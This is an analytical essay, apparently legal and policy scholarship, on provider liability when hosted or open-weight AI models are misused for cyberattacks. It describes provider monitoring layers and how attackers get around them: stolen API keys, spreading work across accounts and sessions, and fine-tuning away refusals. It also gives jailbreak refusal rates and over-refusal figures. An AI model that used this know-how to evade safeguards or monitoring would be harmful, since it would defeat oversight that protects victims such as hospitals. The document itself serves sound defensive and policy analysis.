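Critics' claim that officials don't understand frontier models well enough to supervise them is less true than it was. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities before its weights were released, and the AI Office can bring in independent experts. Getting information from companies may be harder than understanding it. If OpenAI needed Hugging Face to tell it about the attack, a regulator that relied on OpenAI's reports would have learned even later. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". Even a regulator with good engineers would have the same difficulty if it had no right to inspect alerts and account decisions.

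A more serious objection to the American laws is that publishing a safety plan doesn't make anyone safer. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53 to Nolan as basically a requirement to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Companies may also revise their plans, and according to the Future of Life Institute's safety index, as reported by KQED, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger levels. An annual audit, as in Illinois, makes a plan harder to ignore but doesn't necessarily improve it. Article 55 is stronger because it requires providers to reduce the risk, though the Code lets each signatory propose how much risk is acceptable.

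Large companies may also shape the rules they have to follow. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, and signed SB 53 only after its sponsor had softened it in response to industry pressure, according to KQED. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315 in Illinois. They also support a comprehensive federal bill (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That could matter more, since the drafts in Congress would override state laws.

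A company that already takes precautions benefits when a law makes its rivals take them too, so its endorsement doesn't prove that the law is weak. The state laws also don't obviously drive out small competitors, because companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from the main duties. The drawback of this threshold is that it also exempts a small company with a very capable model.

Finally, a regulator can choose to do nothing. An attorney general may have other priorities or be reluctant to fight a major local employer, and a hospital can't force the state to bring a case. Fines also go to the government, not to the people who were harmed. For both reasons, public enforcement works better alongside private lawsuits than in place of them. The Illinois bill SB 3444 would have shielded developers from lawsuits over catastrophes while requiring little supervision in return.

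### The three test cases

In Case 1, where the provider had no warning, a regulator would look at its safeguards in general, not at this one customer. If the provider tested its model's hacking abilities and built reasonable filters and monitoring, it probably complied with the AI Act even though the attack succeeded. If a postponed operation seriously harmed a patient, a provider that had signed the Code would have to report the harm within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. The state laws do not cover the attack because it is far too small, and the extortionist's part in it would exclude it anyway. The hospital receives no compensation under any of these laws.

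The provider in Case 2 faces a greater risk of enforcement because it left a flagged account open. One missed alert would be very unlikely to breach Article 55, but a backlog of thousands might persuade the AI Office that the provider was not reducing the risk at all. In California, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million under SB 53 if the provider had promised in its published framework to review such alerts and did not. A promise made elsewhere, such as on the company's website, could support a deception claim like the one against OpenAI. The hospital could use whatever the investigation made public as evidence in its own negligence suit.

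In Case 3, public rules can bind the provider before it publishes the weights. If the model has systemic risk, Article 55 requires the provider to consider how easily people could remove the safeguards and to reduce the danger, perhaps by delaying the release. The AI Office could fine a provider that skipped this step even if nobody ever attacked a hospital. Once the weights are out, a recall would only stop official distribution. SB 53 also covers developers of open-weight models, but it mainly requires them to publish a plan and follow it. The stranger who removed the safeguards would probably escape the AI Act. Commission guidelines generally treat someone who alters a model as its new provider only if the alteration took more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

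## How much misuse a provider can detect and stop

Every position on provider liability assumes something about how much misuse providers can detect. The more often a careful provider can tell a thief from a security tester, the easier it is to defend a negligence rule over an intent rule. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI describing their own systems, and little of it lets an outsider estimate how many attackers they miss.

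### The layers of monitoring

The provider of a hosted model can start by checking who its customers are. In April 2026 Anthropic was introducing identity checks for "a few use cases", according to a saved copy of its help page, Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. These checks don't stop someone who uses a customer's stolen key. Criminals also get around identity checks on other services. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that automated sign-ups, including the identity checks, at exchanges and online marketplaces and kept the verified accounts for later.

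The next layer is the model itself, which providers train to refuse harmful requests. Automated classifiers then look for what the model should have refused. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage version for a model released in September. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns hacking or biological and chemical risks. If it does, a slower model compares the answer with OpenAI's rules and blocks it if the risk is too high. Some of the fast classifiers read patterns of activity inside Astra instead of its words. When a pattern suggests that Astra is about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer while a second check determines whether it can continue.

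Other checks concern the whole account. If a customer keeps trying to chain software flaws into a working attack, OpenAI may send the account for a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. OpenAI can then watch the account more closely, make the model more cautious with it, remove some features, or suspend or ban it. A software firm that builds on OpenAI's models can label each request with a code for the user who sent it. This lets OpenAI act against one user without cutting off the rest, which Cox could not do with a shared internet connection. But the firm decides whether to supply the labels.

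Finally, a provider can exchange warnings with others. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, and OpenAI (2025) has a similar practice. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page also lists intelligence partners and public sources among the ways the company learns of misuse, alongside its own detection tools and enforcement staff. Without this exchange, a banned attacker can open an account with another company.

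### What providers report about themselves

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), more than twice the 690,000 it reported for the first half (Anthropic, 2025). These figures cover every kind of violation, including use from countries Anthropic doesn't serve, so they are of little use for measuring hacking. In the second half of the year, users filed 52,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the appeals and 0.1% of the bans. Neither percentage is a true error rate, because many people with a good case may not have appealed, and Anthropic was judging its own decisions.

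*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the best figures on hacking. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than this, but the study includes only those with enough detail to analyze. About 80% of the users had misused Claude Code. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, although they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Because the study covers only banned accounts, it can't show how many attackers Anthropic never noticed.

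OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the new model refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests written to get around its training, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The comparison slightly favors Astra, since attacking programs had designed the requests to beat earlier models. The test also left out the classifiers, which should catch some of what the model lets through. But a 91.5% refusal rate is less reassuring against a persistent attacker. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and 20 in a row ought to draw attention to the account, which is a good reason to have several layers of defense.

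OpenAI also reported that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. The new safeguards may have stopped many more attackers, interrupted many more honest customers, or both. The company acknowledged that the stricter safeguards could inconvenience harmless users.

### What outsiders have tested

Outside tests of hosted models' safeguards are rarer, and the most informative one in OpenAI's system card concerns biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, gave Astra a mixture of requests it should refuse and requests it should answer. Astra refused 82.9% of the dangerous requests, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about half. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. The same trade-off would apply to a hacking filter, and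 would probably be worse, because so much honest security work looks like an attack.

Four private firms also tried to break Astra's safeguards with more information than an ordinary attacker would have, such as which layer had blocked them. None found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak, meaning a way around the safeguards that leaves the model useful. This is encouraging, but the firms have longstanding relationships with OpenAI, which set the criteria and reported the results. OpenAI's own searches found new techniques that got the model to help write exploits, and the company says it has since added protections against them. By contrast, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting an attack in the British and American government tests.

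A filter must also be running to detect misuse, however well it scores in tests. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers for biological weapons had not run on conversations with its contractors for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are less worrying than anonymous customers, but a court deciding whether a provider had taken care would still need records of when its monitoring worked and which traffic it covered, as well as its accuracy in tests.

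### How quickly providers notice

Attackers can now finish before a provider has begun to investigate. In one of the ShinyHunters cases Anthropic describes, the attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another breach went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. Yet a stolen Anthropic key that the same group used kept working for about three weeks, and a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist got inside at least 14 of the 42 organizations that Anthropic tracked as targets.

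These periods measure how long the attackers had access, not exactly how long Anthropic took to notice them. They suggest that monitoring whole accounts is better at limiting the number of victims than at protecting the first. Banning an extortionist after three weeks may spare later targets, but it is too late to help the first hospital he attacked. A hospital that sues over a slow review would therefore have to show where it came in the sequence of victims.

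Outsiders sometimes notice misuse before the provider does, but nobody seems to have counted how often. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that accounts the company had banned overlapped with hacking groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already described, though that doesn't prove that OpenAI learned of the accounts from them. The OALABS logs are more troubling, because they came to light only by luck and the agents had flagged so little.

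### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when attackers are rare. Suppose 200 of a provider's one million accounts belong to attackers, and its detector flags 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag 180 attackers and about 5,000 other users.

| | Attackers | Honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 4,999 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 994,801 |
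| Total | 200 | 999,800 |

The detector flags 5,179 accounts, of which 180 belong to attackers, so only about 3.5% of the flags are right. The flags are still very useful, because a flagged account is about 174 times as likely to belong to an attacker as an account picked at random, for which the chance is 0.02%.

Catching all 200 attackers would raise the share of correct flags only from 3.5% to about 3.8%. Halving the false alarms instead, from 0.5% to 0.25% of honest customers, would raise it to 6.7%. That would be difficult because many false alarms come from security professionals, whose work resembles an attack.

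A provider that banned every flagged account would cut off almost 5,000 honest customers to stop 180 attackers. Reviewing the accounts first, at 15 minutes each, would take about 1,300 hours. Suppose the reviewers correctly identify 90% of the flagged attackers and clear 98% of the flagged honest customers. They would ban 162 attackers and about 100 honest customers, so 62% of the bans would be correct. This works only if the reviewers have information that the detector lacked. Reading more of an account's messages may not provide it, because an honest security tester's next fifty messages could look as suspicious as the first.

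In Case 2, the provider wasn't necessarily careless to leave the hospital's attacker online for a few hours after the flag. Judging by the flag alone, he was far more likely to be an honest user than an attacker. A provider that never reviewed the flag would be much harder to excuse, because a quick review turns a weak signal into a reasonable basis for action. The provider can also respond in proportion to its confidence. Refusing one request delays an honest customer by a few minutes, so the provider can accept more mistakes there than when it closes a company's account.

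### What a single request cannot show

A provider often can't tell from a single request whether a user is an honest security tester or a thief, because a hospital's permission to test its systems exists outside the conversation and a criminal can forge it. Even a record of honest work may not show that a user is honest. One of the ShinyHunters attackers claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic and OpenAI both handle some of this ambiguous work through access programs for verified professionals.

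Reviewing an account's activity over time helps a provider detect misuse because attacks happen in steps. OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A customer asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a student, but the two together are more worrying. A change in behavior can also reveal a stolen key. According to the blog rud.is (2026), Anthropic has seen attackers use customers' compromised accounts or keys against those same customers, and caught several of these attacks only by examining multiple requests together.

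Detection also depends on what reviewers look for. Guru and colleagues gave the espionage group of 2025 their maximum risk score of 100, but it had used only 30 of the techniques in a standard catalog of hacking methods. Several low-risk attackers had used more, so a system that simply counted suspicious techniques would have ranked them above the group. Technical skill was also a poor predictor of risk. The group stood out because its software linked ordinary steps into an attack that ran largely by itself.

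Attackers can respond by spreading their work across sessions, accounts and products. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that a user can combine steps that are each permissible into something harmful. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors* reports that Russian-speaking hackers used temporary email accounts to develop Windows malware in one-off ChatGPT sessions, making small improvements each time. AI CERTs reports that Anthropic found one network controlling more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts in a different kind of abuse, where companies copy a rival's model by collecting its answers. Reviewing those accounts one at a time would reveal very little.

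A provider can sometimes link a user's accounts through payment details or internet addresses, but it can't do much about work the user takes to another company. OpenAI observed in October 2025 that the people it banned increasingly seemed to use several models. If an attacker plans a break-in with one company's model and writes the malicious program with another's, each provider may see only parts of the attack that look harmless. To detect it, the providers would have to share information about their customers, most of whom are honest.

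### The privacy cost of keeping records

A provider can't review a history that it has deleted. Many business customers have paid for "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider discards each request and answer after processing it. Automated checks still run on each exchange, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for these customers evaluate every exchange separately. They would miss a pattern like the one Houze described.

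In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention on its most capable models and began keeping customers' inputs and the models' answers for at least 30 days. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and warned in a risk report, covered by Axios, that the change could hurt its business if competitors didn't follow. A hospital that uses such a model to summarize patient records would have to leave copies with the provider for at least that long, and during that time a thief could steal them or a court could order their release. InfoQ (2026) quotes a commenter who accepted that Anthropic was keeping the data for safety and not for training, but still saw a legitimate compliance problem for healthcare and finance.

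The rule also misses much of the known misuse. Anthropic applies it to models it designates as especially capable, which since November have included Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. All the hacking cases in its September report involved the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. That may partly be because the stronger models have better safeguards. But a customer with a zero-retention agreement can apparently still use the weaker models under that agreement, and so can anyone who steals the customer's key.

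In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect misuse while keeping customers' conversations private. The customer keeps the records on its own computers, or OpenAI stores them in encrypted form and the customer holds the keys. Automated software looks for patterns across the records and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. Even after a flag, OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation unless the customer shares it.

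This design protects privacy much better than a month of readable logs, but nobody at OpenAI can easily tell correct flags from false ones, and most flags may be false. An honest customer can resolve a flag by sharing the records. A criminal won't volunteer them, but zero retention is only for eligible business customers, so he would usually need a stolen key, and the key's real owner would have a strong reason to help. The design seems promising for that situation, though it hasn't yet been shown to work outside a small group of early customers.

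### How control falls as the model moves away

Monitoring works best when the attacker uses the provider's service directly. Each company between them can reduce what the provider can see.

| How the attacker reaches the model | What its developer can see | What its developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | Requests, answers and the account's history | Refuse, restrict or ban |
| Through a cloud host | Whatever the contracts provide for | Set conditions for the host and its customers |
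| Through another firm's product | Requests, but often not who sent them | Act against one user if the firm labels its users, or else against the whole firm |
| By downloading the weights | Nothing | Nothing to copies already downloaded |

When a cloud host resells a model, the work of detecting misuse is split between two companies. The host knows the customer, while the developer knows more about how people misuse its model. Google Cloud runs its own abuse monitoring on the Anthropic models it sells. Anthropic has also regained some visibility through its contracts, which apply the 30-day rule on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms as well as its own. On Amazon's service, customers cannot use Fable 5 until they agree to share data with the provider. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, complained that this broke the core value of the service. His objection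 has some force, but the rule shows that a developer can attach monitoring to a resold model if it is willing to lose some customers. A developer that sells through a cloud host would therefore struggle to argue that it could not monitor how its model was used.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself as well as what the provider can see. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that a company that modifies a model can make it more dangerous, even by accident, by improving its abilities or weakening its safeguards. For example, a security firm that trains a model on thousands of past break-ins might make it better at both defense and attack. The firm may not know enough about the original model to foresee this, and the original developer can't predict what every customer will do.

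A provider that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use it. AISI found that open-weight models trail hosted models by four to seven months on attack tasks, so a hosted model's safeguards delay a determined attacker by roughly that long before he can run a similar model on his own machines. The delay is still valuable because defenders can use the stronger model to find and repair flaws in the meantime. Monitoring also catches some of the many hackers who still choose hosted models.

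### Who should answer for a modified model

Several proposals would move some responsibility to whoever changes a model. The European Commission's one-third rule for computing already does this under the AI Act for very large changes. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that responsibility for smaller changes seems to stay with the original provider, even though the Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the provider what it did. Orrick advises providers to write reporting duties and audit rights into their contracts. That can work with a business customer, but a provider has no practical way to audit a stranger who downloaded the weights.

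In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a test based on risk as well as computation. A company whose modification created or increased a serious risk would become the model's new provider under the AI Act and its manufacturer under EU product liability law. This test fits misuse much better than the one-third rule, since it could cover someone who only removed a model's refusals. They also recommend keeping a copy of the original model. If the original refuses to write a ransom note and the modified version writes one, the modification is probably the cause.

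In Case 3, that experiment would point to the stranger who removed the safeguards, but it wouldn't settle whether the original provider should have made them harder to remove. *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, 2026) would assign liability according to who actually controls the model's abilities and require records of any changes. Under that approach, the original provider's share of liability should shrink once it loses control, although it did control the decision to publish the model.

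Williams and colleagues doubt that rules for modifiers will be enough, because there are so many modifiers, from individuals to large corporations, spread around the world. They expect governments to need rules that make the original developers reduce the risk of dangerous modifications, with direct duties for some modifiers if that isn't enough. Starting with the original developers makes sense for hacking. A duty to test its changes could influence a software firm that sells a modified model, because the firm can be found and could lose customers. That duty would be hard to enforce against someone who posts an altered model anonymously, and the hospital would gain nothing from a right to sue a person it can't find.

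## Whether liability makes providers look harder or look away

If providers are liable only for misuse they actually knew about, their cheapest policy may be not to monitor for it. Detecting misuse requires monitoring, which costs money and leaves records. When an extortionist attacks a hospital from an account that the provider had flagged, the hospital's lawyers can use the flag to argue that the provider knew about him. If the provider had not monitored its users, there would be no flag for the lawyers to use.

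### CompuServe and Prodigy

American judges faced this problem in the early days of online services. CompuServe offered its subscribers more than 150 forums. An outside contractor managed the one on journalism, which carried a daily newsletter called Rumorville. The developers of a rival product sued CompuServe for libel because Rumorville had called their business a "new start-up scam". In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), reprinted in the course readings *Software & Internet Law*, a federal judge compared CompuServe to a library or bookstore, which is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel. CompuServe won without a trial because it had no chance to read Rumorville before the newsletter went online, and CompuServe said it had received no complaints.

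Prodigy, a competitor with at least two million subscribers, took more care. It advertised itself as a service for families, ran software that screened messages for offensive language, and gave its "board leaders" a tool for deleting messages. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its "Money Talk" board accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge held that Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper, and so could be liable for repeating a libel as if it had written it. The judge agreed that online boards should generally be treated like bookstores, but thought Prodigy had made itself a publisher by choosing to control what people posted.

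Stratton Oakmont had sued for $200 million but agreed to drop the case that October, according to *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1995). The firm's founders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so the anonymous user's statements may have had some basis.

Franks (2024) told Congress that CompuServe avoided liability in the earlier case because it made no effort to screen content and so had no notice. This simplifies the decision a little, since the judge also relied on the outside contractor's role and how quickly Rumorville went online. The courts also applied different tests, with the CompuServe court looking at knowledge and the Prodigy court at control. Still, any online service that read both decisions in 1995 would have seen that moderating could expose it to liability, a problem the Cato Institute calls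 the "moderator's dilemma". Congress responded with Section 230, which sought to override the Prodigy ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*.

The Prodigy judge foresaw the objection that services would stop moderating. He answered that customers would pay more for a controlled service, which would cover the extra legal risk. That was reasonable for families who wanted clean message boards, but it doesn't work for cyber misuse, because a hospital that benefits from monitoring isn't the provider's customer.

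Liability that begins with a complaint can have a similar effect. In *Zeran*, the case about the Oklahoma City T-shirts, the appeals court reasoned that a service that investigates and screens messages will learn of more libels, which gives plaintiffs more grounds to sue. An AI provider that reviews suspicious accounts is in the same position.

### What monitoring costs under four rules

Suppose criminals use a provider's model for ten attacks a year, each of which costs the victim $10 million. Monitoring would cost the provider $20 million a year and stop six of the attacks. In two of the other four, it would leave records that a court would treat as proof that the provider knew about the misuse. For example, a reviewer might have noticed the hacking but believed a forged letter of permission.

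The table gives the provider's yearly cost in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | 0 | 20 |
| Liability only for actual knowledge | 0 | 40 |
| Negligence | 60 | 20 |
| Strict liability | 100 | 60 |

Under full immunity, monitoring costs a provider money and brings no financial return. An actual-knowledge rule makes monitoring even more expensive, because the provider pays $20 million for it and another $20 million for the two attacks that its own records connect it to. A provider that never monitored would owe nothing because it wouldn't know about the attacks.

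Under negligence law, a provider that doesn't monitor owes $60 million for the six attacks that monitoring would have stopped, but nothing for the four that would have happened anyway. If it does monitor, it has taken reasonable care and pays only the $20 million that monitoring costs. Under strict liability, it pays for every successful attack, so monitoring cuts its total costs from $100 million to $60 million.

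The attacks cost society $100 million a year without monitoring. Monitoring reduces the total to $60 million, of which $20 million is for the monitoring itself and $40 million is for the attacks it misses. It therefore saves society $40 million a year, and under both negligence and strict liability it saves the provider the same amount.

The example assumes that every victim can identify the provider, sues at no cost and wins whenever the rule allows it. It also assumes that a blocked attacker doesn't switch to another company's model, and that monitoring doesn't drive away honest customers. Real cases don't meet all these assumptions, and courts wrongly hold some providers liable and wrongly clear others.

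If only a quarter of the victims with a good negligence claim proved it, a provider that didn't monitor would expect to pay $15 million, which is less than the cost of monitoring. Monitoring is cheaper only if more than a third of these victims succeed. If juries also treated the two awkward records as proof of carelessness, even though the reviewer's mistake was reasonable, monitoring would cost the provider $40 million under negligence law. It would then be cheaper only if more than two thirds of the victims succeeded. Hindsight can therefore make a negligence rule work almost like an actual-knowledge rule.

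The records can also help victims prove which model the attacker used. Suppose half the victims could prove this without the provider's logs, and all of them could with the logs. Under strict liability, monitoring would cost the provider $60 million and not monitoring $50 million, so it would save money by not monitoring. Under negligence law, monitoring would still be cheaper, at $20 million instead of $30 million, because a careful provider would not be liable even if victims proved that its model was used.

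The table leaves out reputation, which probably explains why the leading providers already monitor their users even though no court has yet made Anthropic or OpenAI pay for a customer's cyberattack. These companies have large businesses to protect, and governments are watching them. The figures are a better guide to what a little-known provider, or one short of money, might do.

### Why a safe harbor needs liability behind it

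Suppose a legislature offers a safe harbor that fully protects any provider that monitors, and accepting it costs $20 million a year. If a provider that refuses would owe $60 million under negligence law, accepting is cheaper. If the ordinary law gives the provider immunity, or makes it liable only for actual knowledge, it pays nothing if it refuses and doesn't monitor. Under the actual-knowledge rule, the safe harbor would cut the cost of monitoring from $40 million to $20 million, but monitoring would still cost more than not monitoring.

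Justice Sotomayor raised this problem when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cox*, the music piracy case. Cox's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the copyright safe harbor would no longer have any effect if the company's view of the law prevailed. Carriers that promote piracy can still be liable, but Sotomayor pointed out that the safe harbor isn't meant for them, because it protects only carriers that reasonably implement a policy against infringement. She added that Cox was now free to abandon its warning system.

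A legislature that wants to use a safe harbor to encourage monitoring therefore has to decide what liability providers face outside it. In this example, their expected liability must exceed $20 million. The threshold may be higher in practice, because a provider also has to show that it met the conditions and may lose customers who dislike the monitoring. Even a strict rule may not create enough expected liability if few victims discover which model the attacker used.

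### Evidence that a company would rather not have

Negligence does well in the table, but Ramakrishnan argues that it too discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks. A company can use records of careful testing to show that it took care. But a plaintiff can use the same records to help show that the product caused the harm and that the company knew about the danger, which may add punitive damages to the compensation. The same pattern is familiar from lawsuits over toxic chemicals.

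For example, suppose a provider's engineers suspect that a new model is unusually good at breaking into hospital software, and two weeks of testing would confirm or rule this out. If the tests find nothing, the provider has slightly better evidence that it was careful. If they confirm the suspicion, the provider must delay the release, pay for a fix, or go ahead knowing that a jury may later read the results. A provider concerned only with its legal exposure may decide not to run the tests.

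Ramakrishnan accepts that market pressure creates much of this problem, since bad test results also damage a company's reputation, but lawsuits make it worse. He thinks the problem could be especially bad in AI because regulators can demand tests or disclosure from makers of cars and chemicals, while AI developers have had no comparable supervision. That has changed somewhat, at least in Europe, where the AI Office can now demand documents and test models itself. But the public still depends heavily on the companies to discover what their models can do.

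Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would solve the problem only partly, at best. A plaintiff would no longer need evidence of carelessness, but evidence that the company behaved badly could still lead to punitive damages or a larger award for pain and suffering. Proof that the model caused the harm would also cost the company more, since it could then owe compensation however careful it had been.

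His example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Downloaded copies leave the developer no logs that victims could use as proof, which gives it a reason to publish even though that is the riskier kind of release. Under negligence law, the developer has to weigh this advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release itself careless. Pure strict liability lacks this deterrent, which is a weakness in Case 3, where the attacker runs an open-weight model on his own machines.

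Ramakrishnan also sets out a good argument on the other side, that lawsuits bring information to light as well as discouraging companies from producing it. Negligence suits reveal more than strict liability suits because the plaintiff has a reason to find out what the company did wrong. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him, claims that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Few outsiders would have heard that allegation without the suit. But a lawsuit comes only after someone has been hurt, and it reveals what the company knew only if the company kept records.

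### Making ignorance more expensive

The simplest remedy is to make providers liable for misuse they should have known about (constructive knowledge), so that a provider that doesn't monitor can't defend itself by saying it saw nothing. In the example, this replaces the zero in the actual-knowledge row with as much as $60 million. It also makes the rule almost the same as negligence, with the same disputes about how much monitoring is enough.

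Courts already have a narrower tool in willful blindness, which the Supreme Court treated as knowledge in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A provider that switched off a filter because it kept finding attackers might well meet that test, but one that never built a filter and never thought hard about who its customers were probably wouldn't.

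Another approach is to protect companies that look for misuse and report it. American pilots can report many of their own unintentional mistakes to a program run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally won't penalize them if they do so within ten days. Congress could similarly stop plaintiffs from using a provider's misuse reports as evidence against it. This would reduce the legal risk of monitoring but wouldn't make monitoring profitable. Under the actual-knowledge rule, the provider would save the $20 million it owes because of its records, but it would still pay $20 million more than a provider that did nothing.

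Such protection can also hurt the people the law is meant to help. In Case 2, the flag on the account is the hospital's best evidence. A sensible law would protect a provider for searching and sharing what it finds, but still let the hospital prove that the provider found the attacker and did nothing.

Legislators can also require the tests, so that a company's lawyers can't advise against them. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act does this for models with systemic risk. A duty to search customers' conversations is more difficult in the United States, because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government. If a statute forced providers to look for crimes and report them to the police, a court might treat the providers as government agents, and a defendant could ask it to exclude the evidence. A duty to test the model doesn't raise this problem, because it doesn't involve anyone's private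 messages.

Finally, a legislature can punish concealment. Suppose a provider finds a record that will cost it $20 million in damages if it comes out, and thinks a victim has a one-in-four chance of discovering it. Hiding the record has an expected cost of $5 million. To make hiding as expensive as disclosing, the provider must have to pay $80 million if the record is discovered, so the penalty must add $60 million to the damages.

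A penalty only for hiding records would give companies one more reason not to create any. Ramakrishnan's version avoids this by also penalizing companies that didn't take reasonable steps to discover the harm. He also suggests extra damages for companies that failed to hire competent independent investigators, and would consider making executives personally liable if such a company tortiously caused a catastrophe.

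He doubts that any of these changes to liability would be enough without the independent checks he also wants. He seems right about dangers that nobody yet understands. His argument is somewhat weaker for ordinary extortion, because victims and security firms discover many attacks without the provider's help. They may not learn which model was involved, but a provider can't count on its involvement staying hidden, as the accidental discovery of the OALABS logs showed.

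### What happened when governments made banks report

No country has applied these rules to AI providers for long enough to measure the effect. Banks are a useful comparison because most governments require them to watch for money laundering and report suspicious customers. Like AI providers, banks have to pick out a few criminals from many honest people, and can't be certain about any of them.

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built a mathematical model of what happens when the fines for missing a criminal are too high. In the model, a bank receives an imperfect signal about a transfer and decides whether to report it. The government investigates, and fines the bank if it finds laundering that the bank didn't report. It never fines a bank for reporting an honest customer. The bank therefore reports a transfer whenever

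*q × d × F > c*

where *q* is the chance that the transfer is laundering, *d* is the chance that the government will discover laundering the bank hasn't reported, *F* is the fine, and *c* is the cost of filing a report.

The same formula works for an AI provider that must report hackers. In the earlier detector example, a flagged account had a 3.5% chance of belonging to an attacker, and an unflagged one had about a 1 in 50,000 chance. Suppose a report costs $20 and the government discovers half of the attackers that the provider doesn't report. With a fine of $100,000, not reporting a flagged account has an expected cost of $1,750, so the provider reports it. Not reporting an unflagged account has an expected cost of only $1, so the provider doesn't report it. If the fine rises to $3 million, the expected cost for an unflagged account becomes $30, and the provider saves money by reporting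 all one million of its customers.

If banks report every customer, their reports are as useless to the police as if they had reported none. In Takáts's model, prosecutions rise with fines up to a point, then eventually fall back to their starting level. He proposed lowering fines, charging banks a fee for each report, and giving banks that report well a period without fines.

American figures from the period fit this pattern. Fines and restitution for money laundering offenses rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports banks filed grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But these figures cover one country over a few years, with no comparison group, and prosecutors may have had other reasons for bringing fewer cases. Reporting kept growing afterwards, and the American total rose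 from about 840,000 reports in 2014 to more than 1.1 million in 2019 (Gao, 2022).

*Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) had better data. It compared the number of reports in 28 EU countries from 2006 to 2014 with money laundering convictions over the following years. The relationship was not statistically significant when the researchers compared each country with itself over time and allowed for the general upward trend. Without those adjustments, more reports did go with more convictions, although with diminishing returns. In one of the simplest models, a country with twice as many reports per person had about 39% more convictions.

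This shows that a government shouldn't judge a reporting rule by the number of reports, which more than tripled per person on average over the period. The reports may still have been useful, because the researchers had no conviction figures for five of the countries, and a report can help the police seize money or solve another crime without producing a laundering conviction.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Italy. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes at inspected banks with changes at other banks over the same period. Inspections made banks report more, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Inspectors can look at how a bank monitors its customers, whereas a fine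 for missing a criminal mainly encourages the bank to report more people. Meinzer (2025), in *Know your red flags*, describes a sharp rise in reports, especially after record fines on major financial institutions, and a growing burden on the authorities that read them.

The comparison with banks works well for a duty to report suspicious users to the government, but less well for liability to victims. A bank can usually satisfy its reporting duty by sending a form, but a provider that may have to compensate a hospital needs to stop the attacker. The provider's equivalent of reporting too many users would be banning or restricting too many customers, and a needless ban, unlike a needless report, costs it revenue. Providers therefore have some reason for restraint that banks don't.

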